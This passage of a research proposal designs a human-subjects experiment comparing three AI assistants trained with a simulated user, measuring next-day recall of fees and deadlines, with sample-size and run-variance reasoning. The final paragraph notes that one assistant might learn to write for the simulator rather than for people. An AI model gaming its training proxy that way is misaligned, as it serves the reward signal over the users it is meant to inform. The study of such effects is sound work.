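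The researcher would then assign real people at random to the three assistants, using a different set of invented services. Everyone would have a problem to solve, such as whether to repair or replace a broken appliance, so that they had a reason to ask questions. A day later, without access to the conversation, they would answer questions about the fees and deadlines. They could say they didn't know, and would rate how sure they were of each answer. A confident wrong answer would indicate a false belief.

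The delay matters because some errors become more common after a day, as Cox and colleagues found with word pairs. A second group could take the test right after the conversation to show how much people forgot overnight. The groups should contain different people because answering the questions once would help people remember the answers.

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researcher would need about 250 people per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in delayed recall. The three assistants would need 750 people in total, or about 940 at the start if a fifth don't come back the next day. The immediate test would need more people.

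The researcher should also train each assistant several times, because two training runs with the same simulated user can produce different results. If the runs' average effects on recall have a standard deviation of 3 points, two single runs will typically differ by about 4 points by chance. That difference is almost as large as the effect the experiment is designed to find, and recruiting more people would not reduce it.

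If people recalled more with the notes assistant than with either of the others, that would be direct evidence for putting a memory limit into training. If they recalled only as much as with the assistant that gives short replies, the length penalty would be enough for this kind of task. The notes assistant could also do worse than the one trained with full memory, which could happen if it had learned to write for the simulator's notes instead of for people.
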